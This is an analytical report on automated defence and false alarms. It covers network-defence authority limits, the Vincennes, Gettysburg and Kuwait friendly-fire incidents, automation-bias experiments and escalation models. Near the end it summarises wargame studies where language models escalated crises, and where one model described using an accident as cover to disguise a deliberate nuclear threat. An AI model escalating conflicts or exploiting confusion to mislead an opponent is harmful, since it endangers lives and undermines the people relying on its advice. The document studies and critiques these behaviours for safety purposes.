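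A single false detection by security software has disabled large numbers of computers. On 21 April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software classified svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, as a virus. On many computers with Windows XP, the software removed the file, and the machines restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. McAfee withdrew the update the same day, but technicians had to repair many machines in person because the correction could no longer reach them over the network. Quarantining a file is usually easy to reverse, but this mistake also disabled the means of reversing it. Designers can check for this problem by testing the undo command on a machine that is already isolated or damaged.

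### SecODD and the file migration

Regulators of self-driving cars use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as certain roads or weather. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, apply the idea to automated network defence. An organisation declares which assets the software may act on, at what times, around what data and with which actions. Their example for a company looks like this:

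| | Within the software's authority | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Test machines and sandboxed accounts | Access roles for live systems, services that customers use |
| Times | Normal supervised operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases, change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Actions | Observe, alert, slow, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation, change policies that affect several organisations |

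The software is always in one of four control states. In the advisory state, it proposes actions and a person approves them. In the reversible state, it may act alone if staff can undo the action within a set time. The high-impact state allows serious actions that people have authorised in advance and must review afterwards. In the halt state, the software stops and keeps only minimal powers. Every reversible action needs a rehearsed procedure for undoing it, and the software loses its authority if a rehearsal fails or recovery takes too long.

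In one scenario, a server renames files in bulk during an approved migration, and the software mistakes this for ransomware, which typically does the same. It cuts the server off, ends its sessions and freezes the account that runs its service, taking down a service that customers were using. Kang and colleagues trace the mistake to the organisation's failure to record the migration in the declared limits. They recommend that the software return to the advisory state whenever the schedule of planned changes is missing or out of date, and that it require two independent signs of ransomware before containment.

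The audit by Kang and colleagues analyses invented scenarios. They state that its passes and failures follow from the assumptions of each scenario and are not measurements of a working system. The audit therefore gives no false positive rate.

The scenario also exposes two weaknesses in the proposal. Its rules temporarily allow live servers to be isolated when a severe ransomware warning coincides with a recent check that the system is intact. A bulk migration can produce that warning, so the exception could allow the mistake even if the list of assets is correct. The proposal also places the response in the reversible state, although elsewhere it lists freezing a critical service's account as an example of a high-impact action. An automatic response can combine several steps, and the designer should judge it by the step that is hardest to undo.

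The second sign of ransomware should be something a migration does not cause, such as a ransom note or an attempt to delete backups, rather than heavy disk activity. Attackers may also deliberately strike during maintenance, when the software can only recommend action, so the organisation needs an analyst on duty then.

In a second scenario, clocks drift during maintenance. Staff log in with time-based codes, so many legitimate logins fail at once. The software misclassifies the failures as an attack and revokes credentials across the organisation before anyone approves it. Kang and colleagues would require two people to approve such a revocation, but let the software take milder steps automatically, such as slowing logins or asking for extra proof of identity.

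### Striking back

A defender who counter-attacks across a network must be right that an attack is happening and that the computer at its apparent source belongs to the attacker. For some kinds of traffic, the sender can put someone else's address as the source. Forging the address is much harder when the attack needs a two-way connection, but the attacker can work through a hacked computer that belongs to an innocent third party, such as a school or a clinic.

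If a defender is 99% sure that an attack is under way and 60% sure that the source belongs to the attacker, a counter-attack has only a 59% chance of hitting the right target. The benefit is also small, because an attacker who loses one relay can switch to another. Blocking traffic from the same address stops that traffic just as well, and staff can lift the block if it was a mistake. Striking back may therefore prevent almost no extra harm, in which case the defender would need to be close to 100% sure of the target to justify it.

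The best-known proposal for automatic counter-attack is MonsterMind, a programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. Edward Snowden, a former contractor who leaked NSA documents, described it in an interview with James Bamford that *Wired* published in August 2014. He said it would recognise foreign attacks from patterns in internet traffic, block them, and be able to counter-attack without human involvement. Snowden's account is the main public evidence for MonsterMind, so its capabilities are uncertain.

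Snowden objected that the system would have to monitor practically all traffic entering the country. He also objected that an attacker in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then hit a Russian hospital and provoke retaliation. This second objection is sound whether or not the programme ever worked as described. Faster detection would not resolve it, because better evidence that an attack is real does little to identify the attacker.

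### Provoked false alarms

An attacker who knows how a defence responds can harm its owner by deliberately triggering it, without having to defeat it. If software locks an account after several wrong passwords, anyone who knows the usernames may be able to lock out the staff. If it blocks any address that appears to send hostile traffic, forged traffic could make it block a supplier. Cheap balloons might use up interceptors or close an airport. A more sensitive detector makes such attacks easier.

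Designers can reduce the damage by limiting the rate and scope of automatic responses. Suppose an organisation with 2,000 machines lets its software isolate ten an hour, and each isolation expires after two hours. At most about 20 machines, or 1%, are isolated at once. Without expiry, a fault that went unnoticed over a 60-hour weekend could isolate 600. The limit must also count every machine a command affects, since one command to a shared switch could disconnect an entire building.

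Real attacks can exceed the same limit. Ransomware that reaches 50 machines an hour would spread much faster than the software could isolate them. When the software reaches its limit, it should alert someone who can raise the limit and meanwhile continue with milder responses such as slowing traffic. An attacker could also use up the allowance by triggering false alarms just before the real intrusion, so the designer should reserve part of it for the alerts with the strongest evidence.

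A list of protected assets names the systems that the software may never disable by itself, such as a hospital's patient records, the server that checks everyone's logins and the tools for reversing a response. An intruder may learn what is on the list and hide on one of those systems, so they need closer monitoring and an analyst who can act quickly. Otherwise, the protection increases the number of missed attacks.

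Automatic expiry limits the harm of mistakes that nobody notices, but it can also end a correct response too early. Boboila and colleagues point out that a stolen credential can remain usable after every other trace of an attack has gone. If a block on it expires, the thief can log in again. The software can reconnect an isolated laptop after two hours unless new evidence appears, but it should keep a probably stolen password blocked until the owner has a new one, and keep reminding an analyst that the case is open.

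## Giving a person the final decision

Designers often require a person to approve responses that are very hard to undo, such as shooting down an aircraft or revoking every credential in an organisation. This is useful if the person prevents more harm by rejecting mistaken responses than they cause by delaying or accidentally rejecting correct ones.

### What approval adds

Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, v the share of false alarms that the person rejects and w the share of real ones rejected by mistake. As before, F is the harm of a mistaken response, M the harm that a correct one prevents, and A the harm of asking, including the delay. Approval reduces expected harm when

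(1 − p) × v × F > p × w × M + A

The imaginary classifier from the Iraq example raised about 9 true alarms and 41 false ones. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones, and the delay does no harm. If every false alarm is a fighter with two people aboard, the reviewer saves about 74 aircrew. The reviewer also lets through an average of 0.45 missiles, which would kill nine people if each missile kills 20. Requiring approval is clearly worthwhile here because it saves about 65 lives on balance.

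If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same reviewer would still save 74 aircrew but would let through about 45 missiles, killing nearly 900 people. Counting only these deaths, requiring the reviewer's approval would do more harm than good. If the aircraft were airliners with 176 people aboard, requiring approval would be worthwhile even in a raid this large.

These results depend on v being high. A reviewer who rejects only 10% of false alarms lets 37 of the 41 mistakes through, even though the system still appears to have human control.

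### What the Vincennes recorded

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the recordings of the ship's Aegis combat system with what the crew remembered.

| | Recorded by the ship's system | Believed by the crew |
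|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily, to about 12,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots and rising |
| IFF reply | A civilian code | A military code that the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Type of aircraft | Not established | F-14 |

The airliner was also inside a civil air corridor. Fogarty's team concluded that the equipment had worked and that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously fitted the data to an attack they expected. The ship probably picked up the military code from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the IFF equipment set to receive signals from there instead of adjusting it to follow the target.

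The displays made it easier to mistake the aircraft's height. The large screens showed its position but not its height, which operators had to read as a number on a small display. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, they had to compare successive numbers during a gun battle. The system had also changed the airliner's track number, so someone who entered the old number may have seen the height of a different aircraft that was descending. Fogarty's team did not establish that this happened.

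The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. He had planned to shoot when the aircraft was 20 miles away but waited until it was about ten miles away. The delay did not help, because the same people kept reporting the same wrong height. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody established whether it was. The ship sent radio warnings and got no answer. The airliner could not receive those on the military frequency, and its pilots may not have realised that the civilian ones were for them.

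The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, partly because nobody had detected a fighter's radar transmissions from it. His assessment did not reach Rogers in time to change the decision.

The Vincennes crew acted on the wrong height for the aircraft even though the ship's system had the right one, so the incident is a poor example of a machine overruling people. A simple automatic warning that the aircraft was climbing, not descending as the crew believed, might have done more good than another person's approval.

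### The Gettysburg

Late on 21 December 2024 (universal time), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It destroyed one and narrowly missed the other. Both crew members of the destroyed jet ejected and survived. The Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the carrier's group, which was under attack from the Houthis in Yemen.

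Air Force Times and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reconstruct the night from the Navy's 152-page investigation. The table combines their accounts with a detail from The Washington Times (2025) about the shift change.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Previous weeks | Link 16, the datalink between ships and aircraft, degrades, and the ship's IFF fails repeatedly |
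| About 5 p.m. | American aircraft take off to strike Yemen |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some strike aircraft to defence |
| Before the shots | A new shift takes over without knowing about the IFF fault |
| Until shortly before the shots | The ship reduces its radar coverage so that a helicopter can land |
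| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The ship fires one missile at each Super Hornet |
| The next few minutes | Word of possible friendly fire spreads, but the strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to stop |

The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". A radar aircraft that might have corrected the error was having trouble with its radar.

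The IFF fault was especially dangerous because the people on watch did not know about it. If IFF works and one friendly aircraft in 500 is silent, the figure used earlier, a missing reply raises the chance that a track is hostile from 1% to about 83%, but if IFF is down, the chance stays at 1%. These numbers are only illustrative, since the ship's faults were intermittent.

At 11:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile. Then someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The second launch came about a minute after the first, so even a prompt order might not have stopped it. But the ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet, and nobody could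 have known that the shooting was over.

The investigators blamed the captain's decision as well as the conditions around it. They found the decision "neither responsible nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available on the ship. They also found that the captain had lost track of the situation, the team had been unable to help, and people at several levels could have prevented the shots. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had not taken part in planning that day's strikes.

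The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions too little joint training and a lack of cohesion and "forceful backup" (subordinates challenging a decision that looks wrong), but it leaves out the faulty equipment, which better training alone would not have repaired. That omission is misleading, because Navy officers told reporters that the identification friend or foe (IFF) problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

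Captain Justin Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved Hodges of command, while The Washington Times describes the departure as the end of a standard two-year tour. The Navy redacted its disciplinary decisions, so the public record does not show whether the departure was disciplinary.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six aircrew survived. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean missile batteries or fighters.

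New Lines Magazine's early commentary, *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), described a general consensus that a Patriot battery was responsible. It connected the losses to worries about AI, though it conceded that nobody knew whether software or people had erred. The Wall Street Journal's sources instead blamed a single Kuwaiti F/A-18. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, TWZ could not confirm that report but considered it consistent with the damage to one of the aircraft. Sources for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also suspected at least one F/A-18 and said that a ground-launched missile was no longer the leading theory.

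Air Force Times' later report, *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026), states as fact that the fighter was responsible. So does Naylor's later *F-15E pilot downed over Iran had been shot down a month prior* (2026), which is based on current and former Air Force officials. However, an updated tally in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, which includes events from September, cites only Central Command's finding of friendly fire. The fighter is the more probable explanation, but neither government appears to have published an investigation that confirms it.

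If a fighter did fire, it is not known why its pilot did not recognise the F-15Es. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both the F/A-18 and the F-15E carry IFF. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had theirs on. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should query an unknown aircraft first and, without a friendly reply, identify it by eye. Kuwait's forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers there the day before, and more drones had reportedly just entered its airspace. There is no public evidence that an automatic response caused the losses. If one pilot shot down all three aircraft, the same mistaken belief probably led to all three decisions, so the second and third did little to check the first.

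On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. Two days later, Central Command published a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) describes this as the military's first public explanation. The same day, the Pentagon replaced the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

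Anews' *US military probes possible friendly fire in F-16 crash* (2026) cites an unnamed official who told the New York Times that the F-16 was trying to intercept an Iranian cruise missile when a second F-16 may have locked onto the first jet by mistake. A friendly aircraft chasing a missile could well appear close to where another pilot expects the missile to be. Another unnamed official told the Associated Press (2026) that American forces had fired on the jet. The full investigation is still under way, and the published accounts do not establish what the second pilot saw, whether IFF worked or what part any automation played.

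### Experiments on automation bias

The shootdowns show that human approval can fail, but not how often. Controlled experiments can measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information contradicts it.

In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all trained in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from a language model. One group received correct advice on every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from the second group lacking good advice on three cases, rather than from following bad advice, but the doctors had the facts of each case and still did not correct all the errors.

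Experience helps people catch a system's mistakes, but not enough to make their approval dependable. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time.

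Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a task closer to targeting in two experiments with 558 participants, published in 2024. People briefly saw images, judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed, they usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The participants were not trained soldiers and could not look at the images again, so their doubts were reasonable. Still, the result suggests that people may defer to a machine even after recording their own judgement, which is a common remedy for such deference.

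Automation bias also increases missed attacks. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid noticed 97% of certain events, while those whose aid failed to announce the same events noticed only 59%. An operator who waits for the machine's alarm may therefore be a poor safeguard against attacks the machine misses.

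### Experiments on frequent false alarms

People can also make the opposite mistake and stop responding to alarms that are usually false. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton studied this in 1995 with 138 students who did another task while alarms sounded. The alarms were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, depending on the group. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were real, a pattern called probability matching.

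Probability matching wastes much of an alarm's value if people have no better information for choosing which alarms to answer. If 18% of alarms are real, an operator who answers 18% of alarms at random will, on average, act on only 18% of the real ones. In the Iraq example, the operator would respond to fewer than two of the nine missiles.

Field evidence is more encouraging. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined nearly 500 collision alerts at five American air traffic control centres. Almost half were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no less likely to respond to alerts. One plausible reason is that controllers were already watching the aircraft on radar and could judge each alert for themselves, whereas Bliss's students had little besides the alarm to go on. Designers who can't reduce false alarms can still give operators a quick way to check each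 alarm.

### The snack bag in Maryland

A reviewer's correct verdict doesn't help if it doesn't reach the people who respond. On the evening of 20 October 2025, AI software made by Omnilert was scanning camera footage at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. It flagged a possible gun in the hands of a 16-year-old student who had been eating a bag of crisps after football practice. The student later described holding the bag with both hands and one finger out.

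Human review initially caught the error. In a letter to families, the principal wrote that the school district's safety department had checked the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. But the principal, apparently unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who asked the local precinct for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student and searched for a weapon but found none. They later found the empty bag.

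Omnilert said its process had functioned as intended, and the district's superintendent also defended the software, saying its job was to alert people who would then look. That describes the software's role fairly, but the arrangement as a whole was flawed. The alert and its cancellation reached people by different routes, and the principal could start an armed response without first seeing the reviewers' verdict. A better system would send the cancellation to everyone who received the alert, ask them to acknowledge it, and require anyone calling the police to check the alert's current status first.

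The case also shows how an alarm can seem more credible as people pass it on. A police officer who hears about a possible gun from a principal may not know that the only evidence is a cancelled computer alert. Each report should therefore include the original image, the source of the suspicion and the name of the last person to review it.

### When a machine may err less

People can refuse an order, and they can use information that designers never thought to give a machine. An analyst might remember that a colleague is travelling, and Petrov doubted that a nuclear war would begin with five missiles. On Nyberg and colleagues' network range, the people reading logs were much better than the software at ignoring false alerts.

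The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg were under attack and short of time, the conditions in which a weapon's crew is most likely to have to decide whether to fire. A machine does not tire during a night watch or expect an attack because of the previous day's casualties, although its designers can build a similar expectation into its thresholds. If they have tested it under the conditions it faces that day, it may make fewer mistakes than the person supervising it.

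A 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better, probably because people who are good at a task also know better when to reject the machine's advice. Few of these experiments resembled air defence, so the average is weak evidence of how much a missile crew would add, but it is a reason to doubt that a human check can only help.

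A designer should compare the error rates of people and machines for each type of case, instead of choosing one arrangement for every decision. A machine may be better at recognising a sea-skimming missile 15 seconds away, and a person may be better at recognising an airliner that has strayed from its route. The comparison has to include unfamiliar cases and equipment faults, because an average over ordinary traffic will make the machine look better and can hide failures like those of the Patriot missile system in 2003.

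### Conditions for useful approval

The person needs enough time to examine the evidence, and the designer can calculate how much time they will have. An airliner 80 kilometres away, approaching at 900 kilometres an hour, will take four minutes to come within 20 kilometres. If the battery can wait until then to fire, the crew has time to call air traffic control. In the earlier example of 40 drones arriving within 375 seconds, an operator who needs 30 seconds for a proper check can check about 12. The system should send the operator the tracks where a mistake would do the most harm or where the evidence conflicts, and the designer should admit that nobody will properly check the other 28.

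A reviewer also needs information that the machine has not already processed. Suppose a reviewer normally rejects 90% of false alarms, but only 10% of those caused by a fault that also corrupts the reviewer's display. If half of all false alarms come from such faults, the reviewer rejects 50% overall. Of the 41 false alarms in the Iraq example, the reviewer would approve about 20 instead of four. A second reviewer at the same display would repeat many of the same mistakes, so a camera image, a call to a controller or the track's recorded height over the last minute would help more.

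Holbrook's experiment suggests that the screen should show the reasons for a verdict. An operator who sees only "hostile, 94%" can either trust the number or not. If the screen also shows that the verdict depends mainly on a missing IFF reply, the operator knows what to check. Evidence against the verdict, such as a climb that does not fit an attack, should be equally prominent.

Equipment faults need to be displayed beside the decision they affect, so that a new shift, like the one on the Gettysburg, sees them. The display could replace "no reply" with "IFF unreliable since 18:40" on every track, and the software could be set not to count a missing reply as evidence until someone had tested the equipment. At each handover, the outgoing shift should list every fault and the incoming shift should repeat the list back. If too many checks are unavailable, the system should require stronger evidence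 from the remaining checks before anyone may approve an engagement.

Finally, the person must be able to block the system's response. On a weapon, silence must never count as approval, except where the designer has chosen an automatic response because there is no time to ask. Anyone who sees a friendly aircraft under fire should be able to order a halt on a channel that the firing crew monitors, without first persuading a senior officer. Commanders also have to protect people whose refusal turns out to be wrong, because an operator who expects punishment for letting a missile through, but not for approving a mistaken shot, has a strong reason to approve.

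Designers can test whether these conditions hold by staging false alarms and attacks on a simulator. If reviewers reject all of 60 independent false alarms, they probably approve fewer than about 5% of them in general. The staged attacks measure how often reviewers would wrongly reject a real threat. Some exercises should include a broken sensor or a superior officer pressing for a quick answer. The simulator has to be disconnected from the live system, since test data on a live display caused the nuclear false alarm of November 1979.

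A high approval rate in daily use is another warning sign when few alarms are real. If only 18% of alarms are real and a reviewer approves 95% of all alarms, at least four in five approvals are wrong, however careful the reviewer seems.

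## Keeping a mistaken response from starting a wider conflict

A mistaken engagement can grow into a wider conflict if the other side takes it for a deliberate attack and replies with force. Designers can't control that reply, but they can limit what the system does on its own and leave time for someone to explain the mistake.

### From a false alarm to an exchange of fire

Suppose two hostile states, North and South, keep missile batteries along their border.

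1. A northern battery classifies a southern transport aircraft as a missile and shoots it down.
2. Southern commanders know that their aircraft was harmless, so they see an unprovoked attack.
3. They destroy the battery.
4. Northern commanders still believe the first alarm, and the strike seems to confirm it. They lower the thresholds of their other batteries and strike back.

Each reply is understandable given what the commanders know. The South does not know that the battery made a mistake, and the North may not either. One step of this chain happened in 2003, when an American pilot fired at a Patriot battery.

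Horowitz and colleagues define accidental escalation as an escalatory act that a state commits without meaning to, for example because of a malfunction or human error. Shooting down the transport is accidental escalation. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but does not realise that it is crossing an opponent's red line. The southern strike could be inadvertent if the South considers one battery a limited target and the North considers any strike on its soil the start of a war. A third party could also cause escalation by hacking one state's weapon and using it against another, which Horowitz and colleagues call catalytic escalation.

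### A simple chain model

Let m be the average number of further responses that each response provokes. The first mistaken response provokes m replies on average, those provoke m × m more, and so on. Counting the first response, the expected total is

T = 1 + m + m² + m³ + …

Multiplying by m gives the same series without its first term, so T − mT = 1. For m below 1, this means

T = 1 / (1 − m)

If m is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite. The last column of the table assumes that each response draws at most one reply.

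| Further responses per response (m) | Expected total | Chance of ten or more responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 39% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 63% |
| 1 | No finite limit | 100% |

A little extra caution helps most when both sides are already close to firing. Cutting m from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected total, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the total only from 2 to 1.7.

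The two sides may also react differently. Suppose each northern response provokes an average of s southern ones, and each southern response provokes n northern ones. A chain that begins with a northern mistake has an expected total of (1 + s) / (1 − s × n) responses, including the first, as long as s × n is below 1. If n is 1.2 and s is 0.5, the total is 3.75, so southern restraint contains the chain even though the North overreacts. If the South responds as readily as the North, s × n rises to 1.44 and the expected total grows without limit. Horowitz and colleagues similarly think faster automated reactions might be beneficial when one state adopts them, by strengthening deterrence and giving its leaders more time, but harmful when both states do.

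The model counts a warning shot and a strike on a city as one response each, and it keeps m constant. Leaders may become more frightened or angrier with each exchange. Suppose the chance of a reply starts at 50% and rises by ten percentage points each time. About 15% of incidents would then reach a fifth reply, after which every response is certain to draw another. With a constant 50% chance, only 3% would. The chance of a reply could also fall as leaders realise where the exchange is heading. Nobody has measured m for a real border, so the model is better for comparing safeguards than for forecasting wars.

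### How automation raises or lowers m

Automation can raise m by removing the pauses in which someone might notice the mistake. Suppose 90% of attacks draw an immediate reply, but an hour of checking would prevent half of those replies. The pause would lower m from 0.9 to 0.45 and the expected total from 10 responses to 1.8. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the worry that such speed could produce "flash wars", in which machines escalate a conflict before people can intervene.

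Connecting many weapons to one network can have the same effect. If 20 automated units detect the same event and each has a 6% chance of replying, m is 1.2. Automation may also raise m before an incident. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a state that fears losing quickly may put its forces on higher alert, let field commanders decide when to fire, or plan to strike first.

But a precise system that acts only in defence can lower m. When Israel's Iron Dome mistakenly fired interceptors at its own side's projectiles in 2026, opponents had no obvious reason to respond. A reliable automatic defence may also let leaders wait, because they would lose less if the next alarm were real.

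### RAND's wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which people commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. This is worrying because a commander who switches to automatic mode to look determined may remove a human check just when a mistake is most likely to provoke a reply.

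The RAND researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. A classifier could misidentify a ship turning away to calm a crisis as one moving into a better firing position. The researchers called the study exploratory and recommended more wargames with other scenarios. A single wargame can show how escalation might happen, but not how often it would happen or whether an all-human force would have done better.

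### Simulated crises with language models

Officials may ask a language model how to respond to a downed aircraft, even though such models do not usually control missile batteries. Researchers have therefore tested how the models behave in a crisis. The best-known early experiment, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, used five models that are now several generations old. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives a balanced summary of the results: all the models escalated at first, but peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

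Another 2024 experiment more closely resembled the chain described above. In a confrontation over Taiwan, a new American weapon misfired in automatic mode and caused Chinese casualties, and the participants had to recommend what to do next. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the language models were significantly more aggressive than the human experts, and that their answers depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation.

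In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that simple changes can control much of this behaviour. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with one small model, scoring each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear attacks. Fifty words of general advice about escalation reduced the score by only 8%.

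These are large improvements for a few words of instruction, and they suggest that the 2024 results partly reflected careless prompts. But the scores still rose during the game, and the test did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that surrendered to every threat would have scored very well.

Payne's own experiment gives more reason for concern. Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with both sides choosing their actions at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced one side's action with a more aggressive one and notified only that side. These accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and the opponent could not tell them from deliberate moves. Sometimes the affected side tried to exploit the confusion. One model wrote that its accident might provide cover for a deliberate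 nuclear threat, because the opponent could take both for a single plan.

No model chose any of the eight concession options. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks. The other 75% is not an estimate of m, because an opponent that did not back down may have been following its own plan. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident. But it had already chosen a large nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other, so each accident added only a small further escalation.

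GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. They asked eight models about 151 invented situations, 76 of them crises that could escalate, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, and threats and use together ranged from 8% to 23%.

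The two studies disagree partly because one counts answers and the other counts games. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn, and the turns were independent, it would use them in about 28% of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's. The actual figures were 64% to 86%, depending on the model. The rest of the gap may come from pressure that builds up over a long game, which a single question cannot reproduce.

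The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference could reflect the two countries' actual policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested whether the language a model reasons in affects its restraint, and Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

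A tendency that changes with the wording is a poor guide to what a government would do. Real leaders have advisers, allies, voters and families, and they can make conditional offers that a multiple-choice test leaves out. Simulations are more useful for finding dangerous features, such as deadlines or accidents that only one side knows about, and testing whether a safeguard helps. They can also show that a particular model is too inconsistent to advise a commander, but they can't provide a probability of war.

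### Why accidents have not started wars

The historical record is more reassuring. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, and they write that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. They do acknowledge that some crises and wars have escalated unintentionally, which suggests that misjudged deliberate acts have been more dangerous than malfunctions. They also cite a 1995 article in which Dan Reiter argued that states almost never start a war because they fear the other side is about to attack.

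Some very deadly mistakes fit this pattern. Iran did not start a wider war with the United States after the USS Vincennes shot down its airliner. After Iran shot down flight 752, Canada and Ukraine responded with investigations and protests. But neither country had reason to think the missiles were the start of an attack on its territory, so that case is weak evidence of how two armed rivals would respond in a crisis.

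The absence of accidental wars makes a high m unlikely, but it does not prove that m is below 1. Suppose m is 1.1 and many units could reply, each independently. About 82% of incidents would still end by themselves, and the chance of ten in a row doing so would be 14%. If m were 1.5, that chance would be only about 1 in 6,000. A longer record of quiet endings would make even 1.1 unlikely, if conditions stayed the same. For nuclear incidents, survivorship bias weakens the evidence further.

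There are good reasons why restraint may have held:

- Leaders had a great deal to lose. Horowitz and colleagues quote the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's view that the threat of mutual destruction gave both superpowers "every inducement" to reduce the chance of accidental war, and nuclear-armed states spent heavily on doing so.
- They could often afford to wait, because enough of their weapons would survive a first strike.
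- People had time to check an alarm against other evidence, as officers did during the American false warnings of 1979 and 1980.

Faster weapons do not change what a president would lose in a nuclear war, so the first reason holds as long as a president makes the decision, but not if software can retaliate by itself. The second depends on whether leaders still trust their forces to survive. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on the ability to strike back after an attack. The third is the most vulnerable, because a fast exchange could be over before anyone has finished checking. Automating a ship's last line of defence therefore threatens this restraint much less than automating a strike on the launcher's home base.

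### Limits on the automatic response

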